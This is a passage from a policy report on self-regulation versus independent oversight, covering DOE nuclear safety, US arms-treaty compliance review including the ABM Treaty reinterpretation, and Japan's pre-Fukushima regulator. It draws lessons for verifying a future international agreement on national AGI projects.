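The NRC found nothing that would prevent it from regulating these facilities or others like them. Jones (1999) told Congress in GAO testimony, *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, that the NRC could have licensed the Berkeley and Oak Ridge sites immediately. Savannah River needed some changes first, but none was urgent. The NRC also concluded that following DOE's own requirements generally made a plant about as safe as following NRC rules would.

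OSHA's inspectors counted 75 violations at Oak Ridge, classed 54 as serious, and said two needed correcting at once. They calculated that a private company would have been fined $75,000 at Oak Ridge and $58,000 at Berkeley. OSHA said this was about what it would expect at commercial sites of similar size. It also said that most of the cost of complying would go toward hazards that were already known. Finding the hazards had apparently been less of a problem than fixing them, as one would expect if nobody outside DOE could require it to fix them.

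DOE and the NRC had meant to publish a joint report. They disagreed so much about the costs that the NRC wrote its own.

### The argument over costs

The estimates from this period are easy to confuse because some covered three small sites and others covered all of DOE. They also included different agencies' costs.

| What the estimate covers | Whose costs | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All DOE nuclear sites (1995) | NRC | $150–200 million a year, with 1,100–1,600 more staff |
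| All DOE nuclear sites (1996) | DOE | $3.9–7.4 billion in total, including costs after the first ten years |
| The three trial sites (1999) | DOE | $7–23 million once, then $2–4 million a year |
| The three trial sites (1999) | NRC | About $2 million once, then less than $1 million a year |

The two agencies disagreed about how much DOE would have to spend at the trial sites. DOE warned that it could have to spend $75 million more at Berkeley alone if the NRC applied its rules strictly, because the laboratory might have to dismantle two disused particle accelerators early. GAO found that this figure came from a 1992 report and that the laboratory had always planned to dismantle the accelerators. Laboratory staff had already given DOE newer data that put the cost at about half as much, and the NRC had told DOE it would probably waive the rule. At Oak Ridge, DOE also counted $4 million for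 radiation alarms that the NRC was unlikely to require.

Jones concluded that DOE's estimates of the cost of outside regulation "appear inflated". Those estimates were the main financial argument against outside regulation, and DOE stood to lose control over its own safety regulation.

DOE's other concerns about cost were better supported. The NRC and OSHA already regulated two uranium enrichment plants that DOE owned and leased to a company. DOE's data suggested that regulation accounted for as much as 16 per cent of the plants' annual operating costs. The DNFSB thought such regulation could cost tens of millions of dollars a year at each of the most hazardous defence plants. The NRC replied that DOE could save money by cutting its own inspections. It also showed some flexibility at the enrichment plants when, in July 1999, it gave them an extra year to complete work on earthquake safety.

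### DOE's withdrawal

DOE reversed its position on outside regulation within about six months. In August 1998 the Department of Energy (1998) wrote to the DNFSB that outside regulation would bring "clear benefits" if DOE planned the change carefully. In September it told GAO that it would propose a law to put some of its research laboratories under outside regulation. In November the DNFSB advised Congress against regulating the defence plants this way. The following February the new Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, wrote to a Senate subcommittee that DOE would not propose any such law. He said the trial had not demonstrated many of the expected benefits, and that the costs and difficulties appeared to outweigh them.

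Richardson had a point, because the trial found no serious nuclear danger that DOE had missed. But the NRC could cite the same result as evidence that regulation would be cheap, since the sites needed few changes. Both sides drew broad conclusions from facilities that had few problems.

External regulation remained under consideration for a few years, but only for the research laboratories. In 2002 DOE described its position as "neutral" and wanted another study. The NRC and OSHA said they were ready to regulate DOE's ten science laboratories, and GAO's *Observations on Externally Regulating Nuclear and Worker Safety in DOE's Science Laboratories* found that the necessary upgrades would not be prohibitively expensive. DOE still decided that the costs would exceed the benefits. GAO's *External Regulation Savings in Safety* disagreed in 2003, repeating GAO's view that independent regulators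 with enforcement powers would be more cost-effective than DOE.

### Conflict of interest or dangerous delay

Greta Dicus, who chaired the NRC in 1999, argued to a House subcommittee that outside regulation would "eliminate the inherent conflict of interest arising from self-regulation" (Dicus 1999, *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*). She argued that DOE and its contractors would have to follow one clear and fairly stable set of rules, and that the public would see more of how those rules worked. She added that the NRC wasn't asking for the work and would need more money to do it.

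The DNFSB argued in 1998 that delay was the most serious danger. The NRC normally allows for hearings before it licenses a plant, and opponents can go to court afterwards. The DNFSB pointed to a company that had spent several years in such hearings over a uranium enrichment plant, without success. It warned that opponents of nuclear weapons could delay a bomb plant in the same way. If the weapons programme fell behind, other countries might doubt that American weapons still worked, which would weaken deterrence.

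The evidence for this last step was thin. The DNFSB took it mainly from a 1997 lawsuit, in which government lawyers claimed that even a "modest delay" could have a serious impact. The Energy and Defense Secretaries and the heads of the weapons laboratories had backed this claim in statements. These people knew the programme best, but they were defending it in court. The managers of a national AGI project would probably say much the same about a pause, and an outsider without access to secret information would struggle to tell whether they were right.

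The DNFSB also doubted that the usual penalties would work. A fine would take money from the budget for safety and clean-up, which is close to Konisky and Teodoro's point about public bodies. It thought refusing a licence would be worse, because the NRC could then "overrule the President and Congress on an issue of national security".

The DNFSB objected that the NRC had no stake in the success of the weapons programme, while Dicus considered this independence the main benefit. Neither side disputed that a real regulator could stop work that the president wanted to continue. They disagreed mainly about whether anyone should have that power over a programme the country relied on for its defence. A country that signed a treaty to limit its own AI project would also have to decide whether anyone should have that power over the project.

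Both agencies had something to gain. O'Leary's plan would have abolished the DNFSB and given the NRC more than a thousand new staff.

There were also ways to reduce the risk of delay without giving up on regulation. Congress could have let the president exempt a site, as it already did in hazardous waste law. O'Leary's plan left the weapons plants until last, so that the NRC could gain experience elsewhere. Britain licenses the sites where it makes its nuclear weapons.

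### What three easy sites could not show

The trial showed that the NRC's rules suited DOE's simpler civilian facilities, but it was a poor test of the arguments above.

None of the three facilities was a reactor, a weapons plant or a heavily contaminated site, although such places were the reason for seeking outside regulation. GAO noted that defence and clean-up sites made up 80 per cent of DOE's complex. The NRC estimated that it could regulate Berkeley with a fifth of one employee's time, but that estimate is almost no help in predicting what it would cost to regulate Hanford. Dicus acknowledged that the sites did not represent the whole complex and included no defence facilities.

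DOE chose the trial sites partly because their contractors were willing to take part. Officials at Berkeley volunteered because they were very confident of doing well. Conflicts of interest do the most harm when managers are behind schedule and have something to hide, so a trial among confident volunteers was unlikely to reveal such a conflict.

The trial also left the DNFSB's fears untested. The inspectors couldn't refuse a licence or collect a fine, so opponents had no licensing decision to challenge in court and no weapons work had to wait. A better trial would have included one defence plant with a delivery date and given the inspectors limited power to halt work there, though DOE might not have agreed to this.

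### Restricted access and empty seats

The DNFSB kept its advisory role and remained the main outside check on nuclear safety in the weapons plants. It depends on DOE for access, and DOE tried to restrict that access in May 2018 with an internal directive, Order 140.1. The order defined the DNFSB's job as protecting people beyond a site's boundary, which left out the workers inside. It also let DOE withhold drafts and other papers showing how it was reaching a decision. The DNFSB, which had described worker safety as part of its mandate twenty years earlier, objected and held public hearings.

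Congress sided with the DNFSB in December 2019. It wrote the safety of employees and contractors into the law. The DNFSB already had a right to "ready access" to the facilities, staff and information it considers necessary, and Congress strengthened this to "prompt and unfettered access". DOE revised its order the following year.

The dispute returned in 2026. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the DNFSB's chair wrote to Congress that summer about being denied unredacted reports from top officials, operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous work. The schedules may matter most, because inspectors who don't know when dangerous work will happen can't arrange to watch it. An inspector of AI projects who didn't know when a large training run was due to start would have the same problem.

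DOE argued that some of the requests fell outside the DNFSB's jurisdiction, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). The article, a campaign text on an anti-nuclear website, calls DOE's claim false. If its account is right, DOE was again deciding for itself how far its overseer's powers reached, even though the law lets the DNFSB judge what information it needs.

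By then the DNFSB could no longer issue formal recommendations, because it needs three members for a quorum and had lost its quorum in 2025. In August 2026 it had one member left. The same campaigners blame recent presidents of both parties for leaving seats empty. A president who finds the DNFSB inconvenient can weaken it by not nominating members, without having to abolish it or argue with it.

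The vacancies came at a bad time. On 13 August 2026 DOE announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 and cancelled four of the directives that govern, among other things, its national laboratories and nuclear production plants. DOE said it was moving from compliance with procedures to accountability for performance. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in November, lawmakers said they feared the changes would weaken safety protections and end standard reporting of incidents and injuries. They asked DOE's acting inspector general to find out whether contractors had proposed or drafted any of the new wording.

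The DNFSB is legally required to review DOE's safety directives, but without a quorum it couldn't make a formal recommendation about any of them. A foreign government that looked for new safety recommendations in late 2026 would have found none, but it couldn't have concluded from this that the plants were safe.

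## How the United States judges its own compliance with arms treaties

Arms treaties are a closer precedent for an AI agreement than the domestic safety rules at the weapons plants, because in a treaty the United States promises other countries that it will limit weapons its own government builds. For the most part, it also judges its own compliance. The Pentagon reviews its own projects before they go ahead, and the State Department reports to Congress each year on whether the country has complied.

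### How the Pentagon clears a project

The current procedure comes from a Department of Defense directive, *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2020). If the Air Force, for example, plans a missile test that might break a treaty, it must get clearance first. The same rule covers research, development, exercises and operations. If the Air Force isn't sure whether it needs clearance, it must ask.

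The request goes to a compliance review group, which the Pentagon sets up for a treaty when it thinks a group is needed. A treaty manager chairs the group. The other members come from the policy office, the general counsel and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Air Force can send someone to argue its case. The general counsel interprets the treaty. The chair then writes a recommendation with reasons and includes any separate views from the parts of the Pentagon with a stake in the matter.

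The directive does not specify what a programme manager must submit. A group would need to know the target, the sensors and the flight path to judge a missile test, so the manager presumably provides at least those. Each military service must name a compliance review manager for every treaty and write its own detailed procedures, such as the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI 16-601*, which covers the Air Force and Space Force.

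The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment makes the decision and certifies that the planned activity is consistent with the treaty. This official is also the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer. DOE's field offices had a similar conflict of interest at the weapons plants.

Nobody outside the executive branch has to see the certificate. The directive gives the State Department no seat on the review group and does not require the Pentagon to send the decision to Congress or publish it. Compliance questions about special access programmes, which are among the most secret, go first to the officials who oversee those programmes, and they coordinate with the review group. Secret projects therefore still get a review, but fewer people can object.

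In 1994, Congress required the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to join every executive branch group that reviewed programmes with a direct bearing on US compliance, according to the legislative notes in the U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance*. The agency was small, separate from the Pentagon, and responsible for promoting and negotiating arms control. Congress deleted the requirement in 1998, when it merged the agency into the State Department, and did not transfer the role to the Secretary of State. The director's participation had given the reviews some independence from the weapons builders, but not from the White House, because the director also worked for the president.

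### The yearly compliance report

By 15 April each year, the president must send Congress a report on how well the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The Secretary of State prepares the report and, under the U.S. Code's *Annual report to Congress*, must get the agreement of the head of the intelligence agencies and consult the Defense and Energy Departments. Those two departments build and maintain U.S. nuclear weapons, so they help assess themselves. Until a 1998 reform, the director of the arms control agency prepared the report.

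The law requires a "detailed assessment" of both American and foreign conduct, but its demands are much heavier for foreign conduct:

| | US conduct | Other states' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to include | Substantive ones raised in the past year | Every question that exists |
| Unresolved issues | No duty to repeat them | Repeated every year until resolved |
| Intelligence findings | No duty to summarise them | Summarised in detail, at least in secret annexes |
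| Response | Any corrective action taken | Damage to US interests, and possible remedies |
| If the president misses the deadline | No substitute report | A report from the Director of National Intelligence by 15 June |

Some of this difference is reasonable. Intelligence agencies exist to watch foreign governments, and Congress has other ways to find out what the Pentagon is doing. But nobody in this process has the job of looking for American violations as persistently as the intelligence agencies look for foreign ones.

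The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) covers American conduct in about four pages and other countries' conduct in about forty. Each assessment of another country has headings for the finding, the conduct that caused concern, the analysis, and the steps taken to resolve the concern. The American part has none of these headings. It states that the United States complied with all its obligations in 2024, and that when others formally raised a legitimate concern, officials reviewed it "to confirm that all actions were in compliance". The law calls for a list of such concerns. The public text does not include one, though the secret annexes may.

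The State Department can also record a "compliance concern" about a country when the facts or the law are too uncertain to call something a violation. The report has an entry on Burma, for example. The evidence did not support a finding that Burma broke the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, but the State Department was worried that the country had not been open about its past nuclear work. The report records no such concern about the United States.

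New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is a harder case. During 2024 the United States withheld data, notifications, missile test measurements and inspections that the treaty required. The State Department still counted this as compliance, because Russia had broken the treaty first and international law allows proportionate countermeasures. That may well be right, but the United States itself decided both that Russia was in violation and that its own response was proportionate. Under an AI treaty, Country A could use the same reasoning to stop reporting its training runs and still certify that it was complying.

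The report's section on American compliance is most convincing where outsiders have checked the facts. The international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons verified that the United States had destroyed its declared stockpile, so other governments do not have to rely on Washington's own account. The ban on biological weapons has no such body, and the report covers American compliance with it in one paragraph.

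The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* also criticized an earlier edition for offering little evidence for its charges against other countries. American officials use the findings in diplomacy. In February 2026, the day after New START expired, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno cited the report as evidence that Russia had carried out nuclear tests, but he "did not elaborate", according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

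### The rereading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The idea was that if neither side could block the other's missiles, neither would need to build more to get through. In 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". It was meant to stop Soviet missiles with interceptors and lasers, some of them in space.

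Article V of the treaty banned both countries from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers. Article II described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Under a side agreement, Agreed Statement D, the two sides would discuss specific limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers.

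Until October 1985, American officials had given Congress and the allies the narrow reading. Under that reading, Article V covered every kind of technology, so testing or deploying a space-based laser was illegal. Under the broad reading, Article V covered only technology that existed in 1972, and Statement D restricted only the deployment of newer systems, so the United States could develop and test a laser in space without asking the Soviet Union.

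The broad reading had some basis. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), which supported it, argued that Statement D would have been unnecessary if the main articles already covered future systems. The paper also called SDI development and testing "vital to American national survival", which is a reason to want the broad reading but has no bearing on what the treaty meant in 1972.

The new reading of the ABM Treaty came from people who wanted to know how much the SDI programme could do. McFarlane (1985), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Reagan that officials had found it while searching the treaty and its history "for the boundaries of our SDI research program". *Gerard Smith's Efforts to Rewrite the ABM Treaty*, a column that supported the change, says that Pentagon lawyers wrote a 19-page report and the State Department then had its legal adviser,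 Abraham Sofaer, study the question.

Robert McFarlane announced the broad reading on television on 6 October 1985. The next day Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser who had helped negotiate the treaty, wrote to him that the legal question was "ambiguous" and that government lawyers disagreed about it (*Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*). The negotiating record showed that the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems and that the Soviets had resisted.

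Nitze nevertheless advised against changing the reading at that point, because the existing $26 billion, five-year programme fitted within the narrow one. He also pointed out that the broad reading was inconsistent with the American accusation that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia was illegal. The accusation depended on reading one clause in the light of the whole treaty, but the broad reading of Statement D took a clause more or less by itself, as the Soviets did when they defended the radar.

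The Soviet government said the American programme would violate the treaty. A Soviet commentary, translated in the CIA's *Osolapov Rejects Reagan Offer to Share SDI*, presented Statement D as strengthening the treaty's limits. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, complained that the new reading would gut the treaty, and many European NATO members also opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*.

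*NSDD 192*, Reagan's decision of October 1985, called the broad reading "fully justified" but kept the SDI programme on its existing course, which made the exact limits "moot" for the time being. Secretary of State George Shultz told the allies the same thing. This calmed them somewhat, but the Soviets now had to plan for the United States acting on the broad reading later. A year later, at the Reykjavik summit, the two sides failed to agree on deep cuts in nuclear weapons, largely because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory.

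### The test that was redesigned to miss

By early 1987 the Pentagon wanted to use the broad reading. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger asked Reagan for permission to restructure SDI around it immediately, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*. At another meeting, he complained that the narrow reading was already hurting the programme. He said that Delta 181, a space experiment originally meant to intercept a target, "is now redesigned to miss", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*.

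Reagan didn't give permission. In the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 261*, he told the Pentagon to send him a plan by 30 April 1987 with the dates of the first tests that would need the broad reading. More than a year after McFarlane's broadcast, Sofaer still described the work needed for a final decision as only "substantially advanced" in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State*.

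In a memorandum to Shultz that March, Nitze doubted that even the broad reading would allow Delta 181 to carry an interceptor. Lawyers would have to argue that the interceptor was new technology because it homed in on infrared and ultraviolet light instead of using radar. But the United States had been working on an infrared-guided interceptor in 1972, and nobody had suggested then that the treaty did not apply to it. Lawyers would also have to argue that the launcher was new technology because it carried a new kind of sensor, although the sensor was there only for convenience.

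Some officials wanted to avoid these problems with a reading "broader than the broad interpretation". They argued that if one component used new principles, every component of the system should be exempt. Nitze asked how Washington would react if the Soviets put a new guidance system in the interceptors around Moscow and then claimed that most of the treaty no longer applied to them. Washington would presumably object. If Country A's lawyers wanted to count a base model and its post-training as two separate runs, Country A could ask them how it would react if another country did the same.

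### How Congress forced a return to the narrow reading

Senator Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, attacked the broad reading in a series of Senate speeches in March 1987. He had studied what the Nixon administration told the Senate in 1972, how both countries had behaved since then, and the secret negotiating record, and he concluded that the Senate had approved a treaty that banned tests of any space-based system. He argued that the Senate's consent would be worth very little if a president could later give a treaty a different meaning.

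Sofaer agreed to reconsider, and Reagan sent his new 300-page study to Congress that May. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, Sofaer still found that the treaty did not clearly prohibit the tests. Sofaer, the State Department's chief lawyer, also found that an earlier administration had misled the Senate about the treaty's meaning in 1972, a finding that could hardly reassure a foreign government.

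Congress used its control of spending rather than trying to settle the legal question. Nunn and Senator Carl Levin added a provision to the annual defence bill, which Republicans held up for months. The law that Reagan signed in December 1987 allowed the Pentagon to fund missile-defence development and tests only if they were consistent with plans it had described to Congress that April, all of which fitted the narrow reading. Congress renewed the limit in later years.

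The White House kept looking for leeway within these limits. That same month it asked Sofaer to rule on particular interceptors, to ensure "both maximum flexibility for the SDI program and scrupulous compliance". The request appears with Sofaer's *Memorandum From the Legal Advisor of the Department of State* (1988).

The Senate also tried to prevent similar disputes over other treaties. When it approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in May 1988, it required the United States to interpret it as the president and the Senate understood it at the time. In 1994 Congress ordered the government to keep full negotiating records for arms treaties, perhaps with the ABM dispute in mind. That year it also required any amendment to the ABM Treaty to go through the normal treaty process, as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, later pointed out.

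In July 1993, Thomas Graham, the arms control agency's acting director, told the Senate that the Clinton administration was formally returning to the narrow reading of the treaty. Graham had been the agency's general counsel during the Reagan years, and Nitze's 1987 memorandum lists him among those who judged the treaty by the ordinary rules of interpretation.

An independent domestic body with authority to interpret the treaty could have made a difference in 1985. It would have had no weapons of its own to test, and it could have read the negotiating record and the 1972 Senate hearings before anyone announced a new position. Sofaer was still doing much of that work two years later. The body might have found the text ambiguous, as Nitze did, and its ruling would not have bound the Soviet Union. But the United States would probably have had one settled position with published reasons, instead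 of claiming a right it did not use.

No domestic body could have made the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty permanent. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, as the treaty allowed, and the United States left the following June. By withdrawing, the United States at least made clear to Russia that the limits no longer applied, whereas the broad reading would have weakened them while the United States still claimed to accept them.

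### The secret biodefence projects of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. It separately bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. On 4 September 2001 the American press revealed three secret projects that came close to these limits:

- In Clear Vision, the CIA had a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet built and tested, to find out how well it spread its contents.
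- In Bacchus, a Pentagon team built a small germ factory in Nevada with equipment from ordinary suppliers, to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. It made harmless bacteria.
- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a potentially more dangerous strain of anthrax, which Russian scientists had created first, to see whether the vaccine given to American soldiers would work against it.

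The first two projects had finished under President Clinton. The third was waiting for approval from the National Security Council.

Officials judged the projects lawful because their purpose was defensive. This is a fairly good argument for a small amount of modified anthrax, since the convention allows germs for protective purposes. It is weaker for the bomblet, because the ban on weapons has no exception for protection. Intelligence officials answered that the bomblet wasn't a real weapon because it lacked a fuse and other parts. They could also argue that a device built for a defensive test was not designed for hostile purposes, but many other countries could make the same claim about a bomb.

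The government defended its process as well as its conclusion. A Pentagon spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said that all the work had gone through consultation between agencies, legal reviews and briefings for Congress, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. It also reports that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the arms control agency, which had ceased to exist two years earlier, disputed the government's reading of the convention. Pentagon lawyers had approved Jefferson, but several international legal scholars disagreed with them, according to MDWiki's *Project Jefferson*.

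*United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes a wide grey area between permitted defence and prohibited offence. Work that explores how dangerous a germ could become falls in this area. The same experiment can be legal or illegal depending on the motive behind it, which a foreign government cannot inspect. An AI project could create the same problem if it trained a model to carry out cyberattacks and called the work defensive research.

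Secrecy made the projects look worse than they may have been. Members of the convention had agreed to exchange information about their biodefence programmes each year, but this was not legally binding, and only 70 of them took part between 1987 and 1995, according to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* in Issues in Science and Technology. The United States took part but had not declared these projects. In July 2001 it had also rejected both a draft protocol to strengthen the convention and the negotiations that produced it. Few countries had expected it to reject both, according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002). Clarke denied that the secret projects had influenced this decision, but said that the protocol would have made biodefence very hard.

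The Pentagon already had compliance review groups under the previous version of its directive, *DODD 2060.1* (2001). But a Pentagon directive does not bind the CIA, which ran the project that was hardest to defend. An independent body could have applied one definition of a weapon to both organisations. It might have approved Bacchus and stopped the bomblet, or required the government to declare the projects in general terms. It could also have approved all three, because the danger from Soviet and terrorist germ weapons was real.

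Clarke's account implies that some members of Congress knew about the projects before the public did, though it is unclear how much they knew. Congress did not impose a spending limit like the one of 1987. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the revelations, and letters containing anthrax killed five people that autumn. Congress then greatly increased spending on biodefence.

Congress had several advantages in the ABM dispute that it lacked in 2001. McFarlane had announced the new reading on television, the treaty's text was public, and SDI needed billions of dollars from Congress every year. The biodefence projects were small and secret. A national AGI project would probably be as expensive as SDI, so Congress could threaten its budget. But it might also be as secret as Clear Vision, and then most members would not know there was anything to object to.

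### What internal review has stopped

Defenders of internal review can say that it happens while a project is still easy to change. The reviewers have security clearances and understand the technology, and they see plans that an outside inspector might learn about only after the test. The Delta 181 test of February 1988 supports this argument. It studied targets with sensors and carried no interceptor, although the Defense Secretary had wanted one.

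In another case, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced in October 2001 that the Pentagon had held back planned tests in which radars would have tracked long-range missiles, because reviewers had found that the tests might violate the ABM Treaty. Rumsfeld also had a reason to publicise this, since he wanted to leave the treaty and could now show that it was getting in the way of testing. The United States gave notice of withdrawal within two months.

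These examples show that the Pentagon sometimes follows a treaty reading it dislikes. They are weaker evidence that its reviewers can resist a determined president, because Reagan had ordered SDI to stay within the narrow reading, and Congress had restricted the money by the time Delta 181 flew. We also can't tell how typical the examples are, because the Pentagon does not have to publish its refusals.

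Government lawyers dissented, with some effect. Nitze's memorandum of March 1987 shows that the State Department insisted on calling the broad reading "fully justified", while the Pentagon preferred "the legally correct interpretation". The State Department's wording did not rule out that the narrow reading was lawful too, which made it easier for Reagan to keep to it.

The Soviets could not see most of this. Nitze's memoranda were secret, and the public learned their contents only decades later. In October 1985 the Soviets saw the president's national security adviser announce on television that the treaty allowed tests it had seemed to forbid.

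When the Secretary of State judges whether the United States can verify a treaty, the U.S. Code's provision on verification requires the Secretary to assume that the other side could use every method of concealment the treaty does not expressly ban. A rival that made the same assumption about the United States would give little weight to a U.S. review of its own compliance that the rival could not see.

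## Japan before Fukushima and Britain's weapons sites

Japan kept its nuclear safety regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, while telling other countries that regulation and promotion were separate. In Britain, by contrast, the civil nuclear regulator licenses the factories that make warheads, an arrangement that the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had called dangerous for the American plants.

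### A safety agency inside the industry ministry

Japan created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in 2001 and put it in the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), inside the agency that set energy policy and promoted nuclear power. The minister signed every reactor licence. If safety and promotion conflicted, the law required the minister to put safety first.

Foreign regulators examined NISA closely in June 2007, when Japan invited a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear material. NISA had about 350 people working on nuclear safety, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007). Its "experts" mostly joined from private industry in mid-career and stayed, while its "policy makers" had joined METI after university and moved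 between the ministry's departments every few years. An official who raised problems with a reactor could therefore end up working for people who had wanted it built.

The Nuclear Safety Commission, in the Cabinet Office, did a second check of NISA's licensing reviews. It was outside METI and could demand reports from NISA, but the minister had to consider its opinion, not follow it. The IAEA team noted that the two bodies had never conflicted over a licence. Both may have done careful work, but the second check offered little protection if it never reached a different conclusion.

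### The rule Japan had accepted

Japan had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty negotiated after the Chernobyl accident that took effect in 1996. Article 8(2) requires each member to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of its regulator and those of any other body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The convention covers only civil nuclear power plants on land, so it does not apply to nuclear weapons factories.

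Article 8(2) does not define "effective" or require the regulator and the promoter to be in different ministries. Japan could therefore make the convenient argument that NISA's functions were separate from those of the energy officials, even though both answered to the same minister.

Enforcement is also weak. Every three years, each member reports on its own compliance, and other members read the report and ask questions at a meeting. This is only a little stronger than self-certification, because other governments can challenge a report but can't send inspectors to check it. The convention also provides for no penalties.

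### Tsunami and blackout rules before 2011

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast. When the government approved the first reactor in 1966, its designers assumed that waves would reach at most 3.1 metres, based on a tsunami that had come from Chile six years earlier. The first four reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea.

TEPCO raised its tsunami estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002, using a method from a committee of civil engineers that included many power company employees. That July, a government earthquake panel warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including the part near Fukushima. NISA asked TEPCO to calculate what such a tsunami would mean for the plant. TEPCO objected, and NISA dropped the request.

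In 2006, the Nuclear Safety Commission added rare tsunamis to its earthquake guide, and NISA told the companies to check their existing plants against it. TEPCO repeatedly postponed its final report. In 2008 it calculated, based on the panel's warning, a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Its managers asked the civil engineers to study the method further, and didn't give NISA the figure until 7 March 2011.

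The rules on power cuts had a similar gap. A reactor needs electricity to keep its fuel cool after it shuts down. Under a 1990 guide, designers didn't have to plan for a long loss of all mains and generator power, because power was expected to return soon. Japan also left companies responsible for preparing for severe accidents, which are worse than those a plant is designed to withstand. The IAEA team recorded in 2007 that Japan had no legal rules for such accidents because people there considered the plants safe enough. It suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach.

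On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded most of the Fukushima Daiichi plant's backup generators and its electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

### The parliamentary investigation

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own commission of inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former head of the country's science council. The commission interviewed more than a thousand people and reported in July 2012, calling the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster".

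The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all its power. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it, but gave no specific instructions. In the early 1990s, the Nuclear Safety Commission had asked the power companies to write the justification for leaving long blackouts out of the rules. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States made its plants prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion. NISA learned of these measures but didn't pass them on to the companies.

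The commission concluded that the power companies had captured their regulators. The companies knew more about the plants than the regulators did, and both feared that strict new rules would help opponents in court by implying that existing reactors weren't safe.

NISA's place in METI explains only part of this. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside METI, made some of the worst decisions. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, had the same regulators but shut down safely, largely because its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government didn't owe damages to people who had fled Fukushima. It reasoned that a sea wall based on the 2002 warning probably wouldn't have stopped the much larger tsunami of 2011.

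That reasoning is stronger for sea walls than for the plant's other defences. NISA could have required watertight rooms, spare batteries and a plan for a long blackout without an accurate tsunami forecast. An independent regulator might also have overlooked these measures, but it would have had one less reason not to require them.

### What the 2007 reviewers missed

The IAEA team of ten senior regulators from nine countries, plus IAEA staff, spent six days in Japan. Japan chose the scope of the review. The IAEA describes such reviews as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from each other. The team assessed NISA against an IAEA standard, much like Article 8(2), that requires a regulator to be "effectively independent" of organisations that promote nuclear technology.

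It found that NISA met this standard in relation to the energy agency, and suggested making this clearer in the law in future. The team knew that METI itself promoted nuclear power, but didn't say whether NISA was independent of METI. None of its five highest-priority recommendations dealt with the question.

The reviewers worried that NISA "seems to direct and overrule operating organizations" instead of listening to them. This could be consistent with the Diet commission's account. NISA made many detailed decisions about equipment and paperwork, so it could look strict from day to day while giving way on expensive measures such as tsunami defences.

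The team also praised NISA's regular exchanges with local residents. In 2011, two power companies disclosed that NISA officials had asked them in 2006 and 2007 to help fill public meetings with supporters of nuclear power. Visitors who rely on their hosts for documents and interviews would struggle to discover such requests.

After the accident, people remembered the 2007 review as a stronger warning than it was. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) claimed that the IAEA had given Japan the same advice on regulatory independence four years earlier. Eco-Business' *Japan’s nuclear regulatory reform may be easier said than done* is closer to the review's text. It quotes the reviewers' complaint that the responsibilities of Japan's nuclear bodies "seem intertwined", and adds that Japan took no substantial action.

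The reviewers were much clearer about inspections. By law, NISA's inspectors could carry them out only at certain times. They could enter a plant on other days, but some of what they did there depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the company. The reviewers recommended that inspectors be able to go anywhere, question anyone and see any document at any time.

Nine years later another IAEA team found the inspection rules still too rigid. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who worked with that team, said Japan had never acted on the earlier advice, according to Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016). The Diet changed the law in 2017, and the new inspection system started in April 2020.

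### The regulator that replaced NISA

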